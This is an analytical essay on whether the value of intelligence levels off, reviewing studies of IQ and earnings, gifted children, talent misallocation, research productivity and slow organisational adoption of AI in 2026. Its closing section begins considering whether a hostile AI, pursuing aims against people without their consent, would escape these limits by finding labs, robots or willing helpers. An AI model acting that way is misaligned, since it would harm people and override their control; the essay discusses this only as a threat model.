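Kording and Marinescu expect the returns to intelligence to level off, and they base this partly on two studies of people. The more recent is *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023). Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service, so Keuschnigg and his colleagues could compare 59,000 men's cognitive test scores at about 18 with their wages at around 40.

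Cognitive test scores and wages rose together up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them, although they earned about twice as much, according to Linköping University (2023).

The psychologist Lewis Terman began the older study in California in 1921. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* recounts that he picked 1,528 children whose IQs averaged 151 and followed them into middle age. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reports that they tended to be healthier and more successful than other people. But none of them won a Nobel Prize, while William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who took Terman's test as boys and scored too low to be included, both did. The most successful men in the group had childhood IQs only a few points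 higher than those of the least successful.

The lack of Nobel Prizes among Terman's children is weak evidence. Perhaps one American child in a million born at that time won a science Nobel. Even if Terman's children had a hundred times the usual chance, the expected number of winners in a group of 1,528 would be only about 0.15. Terman also wrote letters of recommendation for many of his subjects, according to the Templeton Foundation's *Gifts That Keep On Giving*. Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* describes him writing to the authorities on behalf of a 14-year-old he had never met. Some of the group's success may therefore have come from Terman's help rather than their ability.

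Later studies of gifted children had different results. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, argue that researchers can see differences within the top 1 per cent only if they use a hard enough test and a large sample, measure rare achievements, and follow people for decades. They describe more than 2,300 people who took the SAT, a test for American college applicants, by age 13 and scored in the top 1 per cent for their age. More than 25 years later, those in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific publication or a very high income.

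Better education explains only part of this. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared gifted people with the same level of degree. Those with higher maths scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

Lubinski and Benbow also report on 579 people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in maths or verbal reasoning. About 12 per cent of them had a patent, compared with 1 per cent of all Americans, and about 41 per cent had a doctorate, compared with under 2 per cent. These differences are large, but about 88 per cent of the group had no patent. The gap between them and ordinary gifted people is smaller than one might expect from the rarity of their scores. In the group's two samples, 7.5 and 4.3 per cent had tenure at a research university. *Life paths and accomplishments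 of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports 4.1 per cent for people in the top 1 per cent in maths, though this group was older and the definitions may differ.

We can learn little about the rest of the population from the gifted studies, but Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) examined it in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*. They combined four representative surveys covering 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. People with higher ability in youth tended to do better in most areas of later life, including work, education and health. The relationship was nearly always close to a straight line, so ten extra IQ points helped someone at 120 about as much as someone at 100. They found no level beyond which more ability stopped helping. On average, though, ability never accounted for more than about a quarter of the differences between people, and for some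 outcomes it accounted for almost none.

### Why the studies disagree

The Swedish result and the others answer different questions. Keuschnigg and his colleagues asked how able the highest earners are, while the other researchers mostly asked how well the most able people do. Suppose a country has 10,000 workers, 100 of whom are brilliant. A brilliant worker has a 10 per cent chance of getting a top job, and anyone else has a 1 per cent chance. The top jobs then go to 10 brilliant people and 99 others. Brilliant workers are ten times as likely to get a top job, yet more than nine tenths of the people in top jobs aren't brilliant. Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income* makes the same distinction between the average ability of high earners and the effect of ability on earnings.

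That explains why top earners are less able than one might expect, but not why their average ability stops rising with pay. Luck may explain the plateau. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next more likely, so a lucky start can take a moderately skilled person to the top. Moderately skilled people hold many of the highest positions because they far outnumber exceptional ones.

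However, the plateau may be specific to Sweden. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Their abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports that ability rises most steeply with earnings at the very top. The top 1 per cent of earners still scored only about one standard deviation above the median earner, so the findings from the three countries are fairly similar on how able top earners are, but differ on whether the top 1 per cent are abler than the next few per cent.

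Nobody has a good explanation for the difference between the Swedish and Finnish results. Terviö (2023) used the same age range as the Swedish study and tried the same nine-point ability scale in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an early draft based on the Finnish data. Replacing that scale with a finer one hardly changed the result. The Finnish records also replace all wages in the top percentile with a single figure, which should have made a plateau more likely to appear. Terviö calls the difference a mystery, but speculates that the countries may classify owners' income differently or that some future top earners in Sweden took the test less seriously.

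How much ability matters also depends on the outcome measured. Terviö cites research finding that about 7 per cent of Finnish men with the highest score on a spatial reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median. A possible reason comes from Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4. A programmer who needs twice as many steps as a colleague, and twice as long for each step, takes four times as long overall. Small differences in ability can therefore lead to large differences in performance on complicated projects, while an assembly-line worker can't go faster than the line. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* reports a different pattern for debt, with people of average ability owing the most and those at both extremes owing less.

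Earnings are a particularly poor measure of what ability is worth to everyone else. Some of the reward for ability comes from getting a job that someone else would otherwise have had, so earnings can overstate its value to others. But they understate the value of invention. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. A flat line on a chart of wages could therefore hide very large benefits to society from a few exceptional people.

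On balance, the evidence suggests that extra ability keeps helping throughout the human range, especially in research and invention. But most very able people achieve nothing extraordinary, partly because they never get the chance.

### Lack of access

Sandra Day O'Connor, later a US Supreme Court justice, graduated near the top of her class at Stanford Law School in 1952. The only job a private firm would offer her was as a legal secretary. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst, Jones and Klenow, 2019) opens with her story and estimates the economic cost of such barriers to the whole country. Charles Jones, the economist who writes about weak links, co-wrote the paper.

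White men made up 94 per cent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 per cent in 2010. "The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth" assumes that women and black men were born with as much talent for these jobs as white men, so many of them must have been doing work in 1960 that suited them less well. In the paper's model, each person has a different talent for every occupation and chooses the one that offers the best life. Discrimination works like a tax on wages in some occupations, and poor access to education makes training for them more expensive. The paper estimates the size of these barriers from the jobs each group took and what those jobs paid.

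"The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth" concludes that better use of talent explains between 20 and 40 per cent of the growth in American output per person from 1960 to 2010. The share depends on the model, because nobody can directly observe the barriers people faced. Changes in people's career preferences could look much like changes in those barriers, though the model tries to separate them.

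Suppose a country needs 100 surgeons and has 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose talents for surgery follow the same bell curve. If only men can train, hospitals would take the best 10 per cent of the men, whose average talent is 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. If women can train too, hospitals would take the best 5 per cent of everyone, and the average rises to 2.06. The improvement in surgery is modest, but similar improvements across every skilled occupation could add up to a lot without anyone becoming more intelligent.

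Children can also lose their chance long before they apply for a job. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children of parents in the top 1 per cent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in maths scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between richer and poorer children.

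Bell and his colleagues think much of the rest comes from whether a child grows up around inventors. Children who moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to invent something themselves, and the effect was larger for those who moved younger. They also tended to invent the same kinds of thing as their neighbours. People who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent computer technology, while those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Differences in school quality are unlikely to explain this pattern, because better schools could make children better at science in general but would probably not steer them towards the technology their neighbours work on.

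If women, minorities and children from less wealthy families invented at the same rate as white men from wealthy families, America would have about four times as many inventors. It might not make four times as much progress, because many patents are worth little and some of the new inventors would have the same ideas as existing ones. But the missing inventors don't seem to be mainly people with minor ideas. If they were, the women and poorer children who did become inventors would be unusually good, and these groups would be more common among the inventors of the most cited patents than among inventors in general. In fact, they are just as rare in both.

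The best evidence on extreme ability comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school pupils' contest scored out of 42 points. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) followed the later careers of several thousand contestants. Each extra point was associated with about 2.6 per cent more mathematics papers and 4.5 per cent more citations. If those percentages compound, ten extra points were associated with about 29 per cent more papers and 55 per cent more citations. Nearly all the contestants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so even at that level, greater ability was associated with greater output.

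The same data show how much of this ability goes unused. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish about 34 per cent fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received about 56 per cent fewer citations. By these figures, being born in a poor country reduced a contestant's later papers as much as scoring about 16 points lower. Some of those who did not become mathematicians may have done useful work as engineers or programmers, which Agarwal and Gaulé's measure would not count. But it is hard to believe that so many people from poor countries preferred other work for reasons unrelated to opportunity.

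### Rewards that pull talent elsewhere

Able people who have every opportunity may still choose work that adds little. *The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) divides ambitious work into producing new wealth, such as by starting a factory, and rent seeking, which means getting a larger share of existing wealth. An official who collects bribes from factory owners is rent seeking. Able people go wherever ability pays most, which depends on the size of the market, how widely one person can apply their talent, and how much of the gain they can keep.

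Rent seeking takes people away from useful work and lowers the reward for those who remain. In the model, the ablest entrepreneur in an industry determines how fast its technology improves, so losing that person to rent seeking slows progress across the industry. Murphy and his colleagues also found that countries with a higher share of students in engineering grew faster, and those with a higher share in law grew more slowly. This is only a correlation. A country whose industry is growing quickly will want more engineers whether or not they contribute to the growth, and many lawyers do useful work.

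*Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2022) found no evidence that the talent of Swedish finance workers had improved, either on average or at the top, even though wages in finance have risen enormously and might be expected to draw able people away from other work. Pay rose at every level of talent and education, which suggests that firms were sharing large profits with whoever worked there. Böhm and colleagues wrote in the 2018 version of the paper that this eased worries about a brain drain into finance.

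This finding is good evidence that higher pay in Swedish finance didn't attract abler people than before, but it doesn't show that the able people already in finance were doing the most useful work they could. It might also help explain the plateau among Swedish top earners, if Sweden has more jobs that pay extremely well regardless of ability than its neighbours do.

### Incentives in science

Scientists who want to do useful research can still have reasons to avoid their best ideas. Most university scientists in America depend on grants, and a committee of other scientists usually decides who gets them. A proposal has to look likely to succeed, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to fund the next one.

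Fast Grants was an attempt to avoid some of this. Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the scientist Patrick Hsu set it up in April 2020 to fund research on COVID-19, and aimed to decide on applications within days. When they later surveyed the scientists they had funded, 78 per cent of respondents said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked, and 57 per cent said they spent more than a quarter of their time applying for grants.

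The second figure points to a large waste of trained people's time, even if people exaggerate how long paperwork takes. The first is harder to interpret, because a scientist free to change direction might pursue a brilliant idea or a bad one. The survey also covered only scientists who had applied for and won an unusual kind of grant, and they may dislike the normal system more than others do.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, have better evidence because they measured results. They compared biologists funded in two ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses people rather than projects, funds them for years, lets them change direction, and forgives early failures. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are usually shorter and pay for a project that the scientist has described in detail. The NIH-funded scientists in the comparison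 had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and had records similar to those of the Hughes scientists.

After their appointment, the Howard Hughes scientists published nearly twice as many papers in the top 1 per cent by citations as the comparison group. They also published about a third more papers that were cited less than even their least-cited earlier work. Both results are consistent with taking bigger risks. But the institute also gives its scientists a lot of money and prestige, and tries to pick people who are about to do exceptional work. Azoulay and his colleagues adjusted for the scientists' past records but couldn't adjust for everything the institute's judges saw. Incentives probably explain some of the difference, but not necessarily all of it.

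The career of Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, shows how the usual incentives can hold back an able scientist. She joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1989 and wanted to use mRNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, as a medicine. She repeatedly failed to win grants for this work, and in 1995 the university demoted her. She kept going, partly because the immunologist Drew Weissman, who had his own funding, began working with her. In 2005 they showed that changing one of mRNA's building blocks stopped it from causing severe inflammation. The main mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 used this method, and the two shared a Nobel Prize in 2023.

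Karikó had both the ability and the idea, but the people who controlled money and jobs did not believe her. Earlier support might have brought the discovery forward by several years, although a usable vaccine also needed a way to get mRNA into cells, which other researchers had to develop. Her case doesn't show how often committees make such mistakes.

### Falling research productivity

Research now takes many more people for each step forward. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) divides the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. The number of transistors on a chip has kept doubling roughly every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the amount of research had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while the growth it produced had fallen,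 so growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of about 41.

Part of this fall comes from the choice of measure. Doubling the number of transistors on Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, meant adding 2,300. Doubling the number on a large chip in 2014 meant adding billions. Measured by transistors added, each researcher had become far more productive. Bloom and his colleagues use percentage growth because living standards depend on it. The decline by that measure is real, but it doesn't mean that scientists are 41 times worse at their jobs.

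The simplest explanation is that researchers found the easy ideas first. Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that each generation also has more to learn before it can add anything, so scientists start later, specialise more narrowly and have to work in larger teams. Others blame the incentives that Fast Grants tried to change. Extra researchers may also be less able than the first ones, or repeat each other's work.

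Bad incentives in universities are unlikely to be the main cause, because the decline is just as clear in chip making. Chip companies compete fiercely, their engineers don't have to persuade a grant committee, and a faster chip earns a lot of money. This supports the explanations based on the subject itself, which are that the easy ideas are gone or that there is more to learn.

Kording and Marinescu treat falling research productivity as another sign that the returns to intelligence are levelling off. But Bloom and his colleagues measured the effect of adding more researchers, not cleverer ones. Eighteen ordinary engineers might all miss an idea that one exceptional engineer would see. The figures are a better guide to what would happen if an AI company ran many copies of a system about as able as today's researchers. Second Thoughts similarly guesses that a million copies of Einstein working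 on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

The explanations also lead to different forecasts for AI. If scientists mainly suffer from having too much to learn, a superintelligence would gain a great deal, because one system could know every field and each copy would start with all that knowledge. If the remaining ideas are harder, a superintelligence would face the same ideas as everyone else, though it might find them easier.

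### Whether an AI would have the same problems

All of these studies compare people with other people, and people are quite similar. Even someone in the top 1 in 10,000 reads one page at a time, forgets most of it and needs to sleep. A study of messengers on foot might find that the fastest runners delivered letters only slightly sooner, but it wouldn't show how much sooner an aircraft could deliver them. So even if the Swedish plateau is real, it needn't continue beyond the human range. Likewise, the straight line Brown and colleagues found doesn't show that a mind far above any human would keep gaining at the same rate.

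An AI would avoid many of the reasons for wasted ability. It doesn't grow up in a neighbourhood that limits its opportunities, and an employer who hires one copy as a lawyer won't think another is only qualified to be a legal secretary. Second Thoughts notes that a human team often has to wait for the one person who knows something, whereas an AI team could copy that member. AI workers wouldn't get ill, and if developers managed to align them properly, they wouldn't play office politics or hide their mistakes. Second Thoughts guesses that such advantages might make AIs several times as productive as equally intelligent people.

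But someone would own the chips and decide what the copies do. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's argument would then apply to the owners. Suppose two companies are fighting over a patent and each puts 10,000 copies to work on its case. If both increase this to 20,000, neither is likely to gain much, but stopping would be risky for either one. The country would lose the use of that computing power, which matters as much as losing engineers to law for as long as chips are scarce. A government or charity could pay for more useful work, as some do now, but it would have to outbid the companies.

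People could also lack access to AI. A talented student in a poor country might use the same AI as a professor at Stanford, which would remove part of the disadvantage that Agarwal and Gaulé measured. But she would still need to afford it, and its owner or a government could block her from using its strongest abilities. She would also need a laboratory to test the AI's ideas.

Career incentives would matter less for an AI because it doesn't need a promotion. Its owner could let a few hundred copies spend years on an idea whose failure would ruin a young scientist's career. But if thousands of copies of one model review a proposal, they may all make the same mistake, so their agreement would be little better evidence than one copy's opinion. Karikó survived her university's poor judgement because other people, including Weissman, judged her idea differently. Owners could reduce the risk of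 shared mistakes by using several models with different training, provided the models really did think differently.

An AI might earn trust more easily than a person in some fields. If a model has correctly predicted the results of a thousand experiments, people have reason to trust every copy of it, while Karikó had to build her reputation alone. A model could build that record quickly where experiments finish within days. For a treatment that takes ten years to show its benefits, even the best model would start with almost no record, and it would still have to persuade someone with a laboratory and a budget to try the idea.

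## Why organisations do not use good ideas they already have

An organisation can know about a better method for years without using it, so persuading one person to try an idea is often not enough. Many hospital patients have a central line, a tube that carries drugs or food into a large vein and can cause deadly infections. Doctors knew that a five-item checklist, which included simple steps like washing their hands before touching the line, could halve these infections. American hospitals still took many years to adopt such precautions widely. More intelligence would have helped little, because the hospitals already knew how to prevent many of the infections.

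In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. The decision-makers may gain nothing from an improvement, or even lose by it. Someone who knows the answer may be unable to prove it to the decision-makers. Or everyone might gain by changing together, but anyone who changed alone would lose.

The used-car market shows why quality can be hard to prove. Suppose a sound car is worth $10,000 and one car in five is worthless. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $8,000, the average value. A seller's assurances won't raise that offer, because a dishonest seller would give the same ones. Some owners of sound cars then decide not to sell, so the share of bad cars rises and buyers offer even less.

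Yudkowsky gives leaving Craigslist as an example of a change that nobody can make alone. Craigslist is a classified ads website where buyers and sellers can't rate each other. A rival site with ratings might suit everyone better, but whoever moved there first would find nobody to trade with.

His main example is a formula for babies who can't digest food and get their nutrition through a vein. For decades the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil, and many of these babies suffered liver damage. In one trial he cites, doctors gave fish oil to 42 babies whose livers were already damaged, and four died or needed a transplant, compared with 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil.

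Yudkowsky blames all three causes for the slow response. A researcher who ran a large trial to confirm the result would get little credit, because prestige goes to whoever had the idea first. A doctor who tried to alert the public would compete with many people who are just as indignant about less important things. A young scientist who ignored the journals' preference for new discoveries would struggle to find a job as long as universities hired people based on their publications in those journals.

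But the answer was less certain than he suggests. The babies on soybean oil were earlier patients, not a randomly assigned group, and many had received more fat per day than the babies on fish oil, which may itself harm the liver. The FDA approved a fish-oil product in 2018. Part of the delay came from a lack of evidence, though better incentives might have produced that evidence sooner.

### Housing

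Housing in expensive cities is a more familiar case. Builders have known for more than a century how to put up blocks of flats, which house far more people than detached houses on the same amount of land. But many cities forbid them on most of their residential land.

Councillors are elected by the people who already live in an area, while most of those who would move into new flats vote somewhere else. A developer may know that a block won't overload the drains, but residents have heard the same promise from developers who were wrong or lying. A suburb that allows building also gets all the noise and traffic, while any fall in rents spreads across the region. If rents would fall by 10 per cent when 50 suburbs each added 1,000 homes, one suburb acting alone would lower them by about 0.2 per cent.

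People still dispute whether cities should allow more housing. Most economists expect more building to lower rents, but they disagree about how much and how soon. In 2016 Auckland allowed denser building on about three quarters of its residential land. A construction boom followed, and economists still argue about how much of it the new rules caused. Some residents also prefer sunlight and quiet streets to lower rents for other people. A superintelligence could design cheaper flats and provide better evidence about the drains, but it couldn't show these residents that they were mistaken, because they may be right about what they would lose.

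### Electrification and the productivity J-curve

Organisations can also be slow to change because they have built so much around an older method. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the disappointing early results of computers with the history of electric power. According to a summary of his argument on HNN, a history website, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was little sign that electricity had made businesses more efficient.

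A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor gained them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work. The new layout usually required a new building, and productivity in American factories didn't grow rapidly until the 1920s.

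Even if a brilliant engineer had drawn the better factory layout in 1885, owners would have had good reasons to wait, because electricity was still expensive and their old buildings had years of use left. If factories last 40 years and owners rebuild them only when they wear out, only a quarter of factories would have the best design ten years after every architect had learned it.

Reorganisation can make a useful technology look harmful at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning everyone's work around the technology. Output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10 per cent fall in productivity because they don't count the redesign as output. If output later rises to 120, they record a large gain but credit none of it to the earlier investment.

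Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named the pattern after the shape of its graph. They estimated that counting such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 15.9 per cent above the official figure. In the 2018 version, they put the gap at 11.3 per cent for 2004 and found that the effects of AI were small but growing.

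The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology because its first results are poor, but it isn't evidence that gains will come later. Firms that reorganise around a useless technology also spend a lot with nothing to show for it, so useful and useless technologies look the same until the gains appear or fail to appear.

### Adoption as the speed limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow the same course as electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Slow adoption would therefore keep AI's effects gradual even if the technology kept improving fast.

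In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. For instance, a product has to be reliable as well as capable, and users need time to learn it. He cites an early estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He expects the full effects to take decades.

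Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits would remain even if AI learned to improve itself, because a better design doesn't change anything outside the AI system. They point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from not modernising it is obvious. Airlines gain little from fitting new equipment until controllers can use it, and controllers gain little until most aircraft have it. Nor can anyone stop air traffic for a year to replace everything at once.

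Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence alone doesn't replace old equipment. But adapting also takes a lot of thinking, and a superintelligence could do much of it. It could write the new procedures, teach each controller individually and test the new system alongside the old one. That would probably shorten the time people take to learn a tool much more than the time a legislature takes to change a law. They don't explore this possibility far because they consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

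They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. This follows from their argument, but it means that tests of what AI can do will never settle whether they are right. The relevant evidence is what happens after organisations start using AI, which three studies from 2026 measured in different ways.

### Code review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more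 than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

AI probably didn't cause all of this. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier records and with coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI raised output to about 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two other methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, which could be due to chance. Developers produced about 12 per cent more when they started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came gradually as they used it more.

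The people who had to check the extra code soon fell behind. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and commented on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

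Review was therefore a bottleneck, but the company got round much of it in less than a year. This is evidence against the idea that organisations always take decades to adapt. It is less clear whether the company lost anything. Developers didn't have to undo accepted changes more often than before, but that measure misses hidden faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Some projects simply check less. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

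The gain was 44 per cent in collections of code started since 2022, but only 12 per cent in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. This resembles electrification, where the new technology worked best in new buildings. But He and colleagues can't separate the effect of the code's age from that of its older programming technology, so the cause may be a weakness of the AI rather than of the organisation. The company paid for unlimited AI tools and encouraged people to experiment, so most companies would probably gain less.

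### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, and compared how their work changed. The table shows the effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, and of interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

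| Work per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With autonomous agents included, AI raised commits by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the agents can't publish releases and so count as having no effect on them. Without the agents, AI still raised commits by about 140 per cent, nearly five times as much as releases.

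Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links. Their model treats software as a chain of stages, each combining the output of the previous stage with human work. The elasticity of substitution that best fits the autocomplete figures is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Charles Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. With this value, their formula implies that an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9.5 per cent.

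Interactive agents raised releases by twice that. So either the formula is wrong or these agents also sped up some of the later work, such as preparing changes for review. Demirer and colleagues think the agents did help at later stages, and that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the chain as AI improves. If they are right, the 0.25 figure applies to a particular division of labour between people and AI, which would be different for a superintelligence that could also test, approve and publish software.

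The app stores show a further gap between making software and getting people to use it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them. People also have limited time to spend on their phones, so use wouldn't double even if every new app were excellent. These explanations have little to do with slow organisations. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where slow organisations would matter most.

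Other data on programmers show small gains in finished work. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised the output of code by only 3.6 per cent. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that new software packages now get about 13 updates in their first year, compared with six for packages from 2014. However, the number had already reached ten in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

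### Company profits

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about their employers' use of AI. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent of respondents said their employer was using AI agents at scale, up from 27 per cent a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). But only 37 per cent of all respondents said AI had contributed anything to operating profit. The figure for 2025 was 39 per cent, according to IT Brief Australia.

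These two results cover different groups, because the 37 per cent includes smaller companies, where the use of agents at scale stayed at 22 per cent. The question about profit also covered only whether AI had any effect, so a company whose gain rose from 1 per cent of profit to 4 per cent would count the same in both years. But the share reporting a significant benefit worth at least 5 per cent of profit also stayed at about 6 per cent, so a large hidden increase is unlikely.

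Profit is a poor measure of what AI achieves, because competition can force firms to pass the gains on to customers. If every insurer halves the cost of handling a claim, they may all cut their prices and earn the same as before. The survey also can't distinguish slow organisations from unreliable AI, because either could leave profits unchanged.

The best evidence for an organisational limit is that nearly three quarters of the most successful group said they had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others, as we would expect from David's history. But respondents were describing their own employers, and a manager whose AI project went well may be more inclined to call the changes fundamental. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising companies, which is a reason for some caution about its interpretation.

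### New firms

Even if most existing companies adapt slowly, new firms may spread the use of AI quickly. A new firm has no old software, no departments to protect and no managers whose jobs depend on the present arrangement. It can give AI most of the work from the start and charge less than its older rivals, who must then change or lose customers. If such firms began with 1 per cent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have more than half of it within six years.

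A few new companies have grown very fast with hardly any staff. The Israeli programmer Maor Shlomo started Base44, which lets people create apps by describing them, around the beginning of 2025. About six months later, when Base44 had eight employees, the website company Wix bought it for $80 million. But we can't infer much from one success about how often such firms succeed. Base44 also sold a tool for making software, the kind of work in which AI is most advanced, and it became part of an older company instead of replacing one.

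None of the three studies from 2026 looks separately at firms founded since 2024. The company that He and colleagues studied has code dating from 2012. The app store evidence comes closest to covering new firms, because anyone can enter the stores cheaply. Newcomers there released many more products, but use did not increase. McKinsey's survey found that large companies were adopting agents faster than smaller ones, but many smaller companies are also old, so this doesn't compare new firms with old ones.

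Existing companies can also use AI to defend themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their employer had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI. That lets a company avoid a slow supplier, but it also takes a customer away from any new firm hoping to sell that software.

Competition works best where customers can easily switch. A hospital needs a licence, and patients can't easily judge whether a cheaper one is safe. Nobody can set up a rival to the FDA or to a city's planning department. People and companies can sometimes go where the rules are better, as drug companies do when they run early trials in Australia, but someone who wants to build flats in San Francisco has to follow that city's rules.

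### Cheaper checking, coordination and bargaining

A superintelligence could also address Yudkowsky's causes directly. If an AI could inspect a used car for a few dollars and buyers trusted the result, honest sellers would get the full $10,000. An AI could likewise help people who have a good idea but can't prove it, provided the evidence exists. But no inspection could have shown in advance how babies would do on fish oil. Both sides also have to trust the inspector, and a buyer has little reason to trust an AI that the seller chose and paid for.

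AI might help most where everyone would gain if they all changed together. A Craigslist user could promise to move to a better site if 10,000 others in the same city did too, so nobody would risk moving alone. Crowdfunding websites already use conditional promises like this, but few people bother to arrange them for everyday problems. An AI assistant could find such agreements and sign its owner up with almost no effort.

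Bargaining can block a project that could leave everyone better off. Suppose a block of flats would earn its builder $5 million and cost each of 100 neighbours $20,000 in lost light and extra noise. The builder could pay every neighbour $30,000 and still keep $2 million. But if the builder needs everyone's consent, each neighbour has a reason to claim a larger loss, such as $100,000. If they all do, the claims add up to $10 million, which is more than the builder would earn, so the builder drops the project.

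The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this difficulty exists even between one buyer and one seller. If neither knows what the item is worth to the other, and it isn't certain that a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Greater intelligence can't overturn the theorem, but it might make these valuations less private by estimating each neighbour's real loss from house prices and past behaviour. The council would still have to let the builder go ahead despite objections from anyone who rejected the estimate.

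AI would help least where the people in charge stand to lose from a change, because they could use it to resist. *To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?*, an essay on the blog Uncaged Minds, suggests that a bureaucracy might use a brilliant planning system to make better presentations defending what it already planned to do. This is speculation, but opponents of a new building could easily do something similar. If AI let them file a thousand well-argued objections in an afternoon, and the law required an official to consider each one, the builder might wait longer than before.

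## Whether the same limits would hold back a hostile AI

Most of the delays described so far affect people who need customers, regulators or neighbours to agree before they can lawfully sell a drug, open a factory or build flats. A hostile AI, meaning one that pursues its aims against people's interests and without their consent, could do without much of that agreement. It would still need something to act with, such as a laboratory, a robot or a person willing to work for it.

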